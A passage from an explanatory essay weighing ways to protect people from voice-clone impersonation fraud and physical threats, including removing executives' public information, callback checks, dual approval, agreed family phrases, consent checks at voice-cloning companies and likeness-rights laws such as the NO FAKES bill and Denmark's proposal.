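Confino found archived versions of the insurers' pages within two days of the shooting. Anyone who had missed the originals could read the copies and learn from the news coverage which pages to look for. Around the same time, posters with health executives' names and faces appeared on New York streets, according to ABC News' *Companies tighten security after a health care CEO's killing*.

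Other organisations had their own reasons to publish the same facts. A Hawaii state health agency hosts UnitedHealthcare's *Disclosure of Ownership and Management Information* (2024), which names the same ten directors as the shareholder document. *Stephen J. Hemsley*, a biography on the website of Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, gives the career, university and charitable interests of the man who took over as head of UnitedHealth in May 2025. *Elevance Health's CEO started her career as a pro basketball player* (Glodek, 2026) profiles the head of a company that had removed its leadership page, and includes a picture supplied partly by the company.

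Copies of organisational data at least go out of date. Suppose 15% of the people on a staff page change jobs each year. An archived copy would be 85% correct after one year and about 61% correct after three (0.85³ ≈ 0.61). UnitedHealth's shareholder document of April 2025 named a chief executive who had lost the post by the end of May, so an impersonator who relied on it in June would have posed as the former chief executive.

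Voices change much more slowly than staff lists. A four-year-old recording of the pump company's finance director would probably still produce a usable voice clone. Deleting a staff list therefore becomes more effective as existing copies go out of date, provided the company doesn't announce every change, but deleting a recording does little if somebody has already copied it.

Some security professionals also doubt that obscurity keeps people safe. In ASIS International's *How Executive Protection is Changing One Year After UnitedHealthcare CEO Attack*, Dale Buckner, who runs the security company Global Guardian, says someone with a grievance can easily find chief executives' homes, offices and children's schools, even though some executives think they are safe because the public doesn't know who they are. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, also warns that fragments of data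 reappear long after the original source is gone.

The same ASIS article reports that the feared copycat attacks never came. This is poor evidence that removing pages worked, because several large insurers had not removed theirs. It is even weaker evidence that removing pages reduces fraud. To measure the effect on fraud, a company would have to count impersonation attempts before and after a removal, and compare them with attempts at similar companies that removed nothing.

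Removing public information could protect a company even if it only makes that company a less convenient target than other companies. That may be a good reason for one company to do it, but if the fraudsters move on to the next company, total losses stay about the same.

### Who pays for withdrawal?

A well-known chief executive can probably do without a web page. But Jeff Krakoff, a public relations adviser quoted by Troy, thinks even executives should stay visible, because hiding could confirm the public's low opinion of large companies. He calls podcasts and media interviews low-risk ways to do this. They may carry little risk of violence, but podcasts are among the recordings Cooper warns about, and they often capture an executive's everyday way of talking. The two men's advice therefore conflicts when an executive is invited onto a podcast.

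Junior staff usually have less choice about what they make public and more to lose by holding back. The pump company's controller may need a public profile to find his next job, whereas recruiters already know the finance director. A young researcher who keeps her talks offline may miss an invitation or a collaborator, while a famous professor would lose little by doing the same. Musicians, actors and broadcasters can't keep their voices private without giving up their work.

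Staff who deal with customers can still be reached after a company removes its executives' details from public view. ASIS International reports that UnitedHealthcare employees received death threats after the company's chief executive was killed. If a company removes its leaders' names but still publishes its press officer's mobile number, the press officer is easier to find than the more powerful people it has protected.

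**Journalists** use public information and also need to publish information about themselves. Reporters used archived pages to establish what the insurers had removed. 404 Media's article on the removals gives the reporter's contact details and invites insurance employees to get in touch. A reporter who hid those details to avoid impersonation would hear from fewer sources.

**People who already face harassment** may have an urgent reason to publish less. A photograph taken outside an office can help a stalker find someone, and a callback check won't prevent that. They should be able to refuse a staff portrait or a public recording without losing opportunities at work. But if this protection for people in danger became a general rule, anyone who still appeared in public would seem careless, and it would be easier to blame victims for having spoken in public.

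Governments are the least able to cut back on what they publish. Voters need to hear ministers, and patients on public insurance have an interest in knowing who runs the companies their state pays. An agency could leave private phone numbers out of its documents with almost no harm to either group, but removing the names would defeat the purpose of publishing the documents.

Direct phone numbers, children's schools and travel plans rarely need to be public, so the drawbacks of withholding them are acceptable. The drawbacks are far too great for information that often needs to be public, such as names, responsibilities and recorded speeches.

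### Checking the request instead of the voice

Callback checks limit what an impersonator can do with public material without requiring anyone to remove it. The pump company's controller ends the call, then rings the finance director on the number in the company's records. Even a perfect clone then fails unless the impostor can also answer her phone. Cooper recommends this check for urgent transfers, and Konstantinidi advises companies to stop relying on voice alone or on any single channel.

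Callbacks cost little. If the company makes 40 large payments a month and each callback takes five minutes, the calls take 40 hours a year, which costs €2,400 at €60 an hour. If a successful fraud would cost €2 million and callbacks would stop 80% of such frauds, the callbacks pay for themselves when the yearly chance of being defrauded without them exceeds 0.15%, or about one in 670. This leaves out delays when the director is asleep in Singapore, which could matter in a real takeover.

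Callbacks fail when somebody has diverted the phone or changed the number on file, as allegedly happened at Clorox. They also fail when the employee calls the wrong person. At Fideuram, the finance director would have had to call Intesa's chief executive, who had supposedly started the request, rather than the chairman.

A more ordinary weakness is that employees don't make the call. Arup's employee contacted head office only after the fifteenth transfer. Calling a superior to check that a request really came from her can feel like an accusation, particularly if she often demands speed and calls from unfamiliar phones. Requiring the call for every large payment makes it less awkward, but only if executives never punish anyone for making it.

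**Two approvers** help most when they judge separately. If each independently misses 30% of frauds, only 9% get past both. But if the second approves 90% of the frauds the first accepted, 27% get past both. Fideuram was like the second case, because the finance director received the request from a chairman who believed it. At the New York investment firm, however, the operations department caught the fraud.

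The second approver should therefore contact the source of the request without relying on the first approver's account of it. This takes longer and may be impossible in a small business where one person handles all the money.

**Agreed phrases** suit families, who have no payments staff to check a request. In its December 2024 notice, the FBI advised relatives to choose a secret word or phrase to verify one another's identity. A phrase works even when a genuine relative has lost their phone and is calling from a stranger's. However, frightened relatives may forget to ask for the phrase, or forget the phrase itself. It is also no longer secure once someone says it in a recorded conversation or writes it in an email that a thief can read. Asking a new question about a private conversation, as happened at Ferrari, removes the need to remember a phrase but requires quick thinking.

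None of these checks works well between strangers. A newspaper reporter has no number on file for an anonymous source, and a charity can't ask a new donor for an agreed phrase.

The evidence for verification comes mostly from individual cases and from how the checks work, rather than from trials. It is still stronger than the evidence for removal, because a callback, unlike removal, can defeat an impersonator who already has the recording. Surveys add little to this evidence. Pogorelec (2026), in *Deepfakes become a board priority once an executive falls for one*, reports that only 10% of security leaders said their organisations had purpose-built defences against deepfakes. But the survey is by Pindrop, which sells such defences, and a company with a strict callback rule might well have answered no.

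### Asking the speaker's permission

Voice-cloning companies could also refuse to copy a voice without the speaker's consent. A basic check is to have customers tick a box declaring that they have the right to use the recording. A stronger one is to have the speaker read a new sentence aloud and compare that voice with the sample.

In March 2025 Consumer Reports published a test of voice-cloning products from six companies. With four of the products, its researchers could easily clone a voice from publicly available audio, because the companies required little more than the customer's own declaration of consent. The other two companies had taken steps that made unauthorised cloning harder, which shows that stronger checks were practical. The test covered only part of the market, and the companies may have changed their checks since.

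Strict checks would inconvenience some people with a good reason to clone a voice. Someone who has lost the ability to speak can't read a sentence aloud, even if a company could recreate something close to their voice from old recordings. The company could handle such cases individually, with help from a relative or a doctor, but this would cost more than an automatic check.

The larger weakness is software that no company supervises. The International AI Safety Report 2026, by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that many tools for making fake content are free and require little expertise. When developers release a cloning model openly, anybody can run a copy on their own computer, and the developers can't add a consent check to that copy afterwards.

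The effect of consent checks depends on how many fraudsters would switch to tools without them. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of fraudsters use commercial products and that strict checks turn away 90% of that group. If half of those turned away give up, fraudulent cloning falls by about 32% (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5). If only a tenth give up, it falls by about 6%. An organised gang would probably switch, but a teenager imitating a head teacher or a former partner acting on impulse might not, so the checks may prevent more harassment than large-scale fraud.

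### Rights over a likeness

Lawmakers have also tried to give people legal control over copies of their voice and face. Senators introduced the best-known American proposal, the NO FAKES bill, in 2024 and reintroduced it in April 2025 after it lapsed at the end of the previous Congress. The 2025 version would let people sue over realistic digital replicas made without their permission. Platforms would have to remove such replicas after a valid notice, and companies whose products were designed primarily to make them could be liable. The bill has exceptions for uses such as news, commentary and parody.

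In 2025, Denmark's government proposed amending copyright law to ban people from publicly sharing realistic digital imitations of another person's appearance or voice without that person's consent. The protection would cover ordinary people as well as performers and last for 50 years after death. The government intended the change to take effect on 31 March 2026.

Either approach could help someone whose face appears in a fake advertisement, but neither is well suited to fraudulent phone calls. A call leaves no post for a platform to remove, and the Danish proposal concerns imitations made available to the public, not private calls. Fraud is also already a crime, and a gang that ignores criminal law is unlikely to be deterred by the risk of a civil lawsuit.

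The rights would also belong to the person imitated. The pump company's finance director might have a claim over her cloned voice, but the company would bear the loss. Both would still have to find the fraudster. The liability for makers of cloning products could matter more, because those companies are easier to find and able to pay damages, and they might introduce better consent checks to avoid being sued.

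Record companies and performers' unions support the NO FAKES bill because unauthorised copies compete with their work. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, opposes it. The group argued in 2025 that the bill would push platforms towards automatic filters that remove lawful speech, and would make it too easy to identify anonymous users. The objection is especially strong for satire about politicians, because they have the strongest motive to demand its removal and voters most need to be able to mock them.

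### Advice for different dangers

Much of the disagreement over exposure comes from people worrying about different harms. SecurityInfoWatch's *As executive threats soar, information hardening is key to security* (2025) recommends limiting executives' sensitive personal information, mainly to protect them from physical attack. Removing home addresses makes sense because they are useful to attackers and the public seldom needs them. The privacy group EPIC took a similar position when it defended New Jersey's law on judges' addresses.

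For fraud, the advice shifts towards verification. The FBI recommends both limiting recordings and calling back, but it suggests limiting recordings only "if possible", and people who can't do that can still call back. In November 2026 Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Fraudsters allegedly used AI to impersonate CEOs* responded to the New York indictment by advising readers to watch for urgency and secrecy, and to ask whether their leaders would normally contact them. These checks test the pretext, so they don't depend on recognising a fake voice. But real takeovers are also urgent and secret, so a suspicious employee still needs a number to call.

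Some companies that develop voice cloning agree that voices deserve less trust. In March 2024 OpenAI described a cloning system it was withholding from general release, and urged banks to phase out voice as a way to confirm customers' identity. The advice suits OpenAI because it leaves part of the work of preventing fraud to other companies, but it is still sound. A bank that follows it is safer from every cloning system, including those whose developers never ask for speakers' consent.
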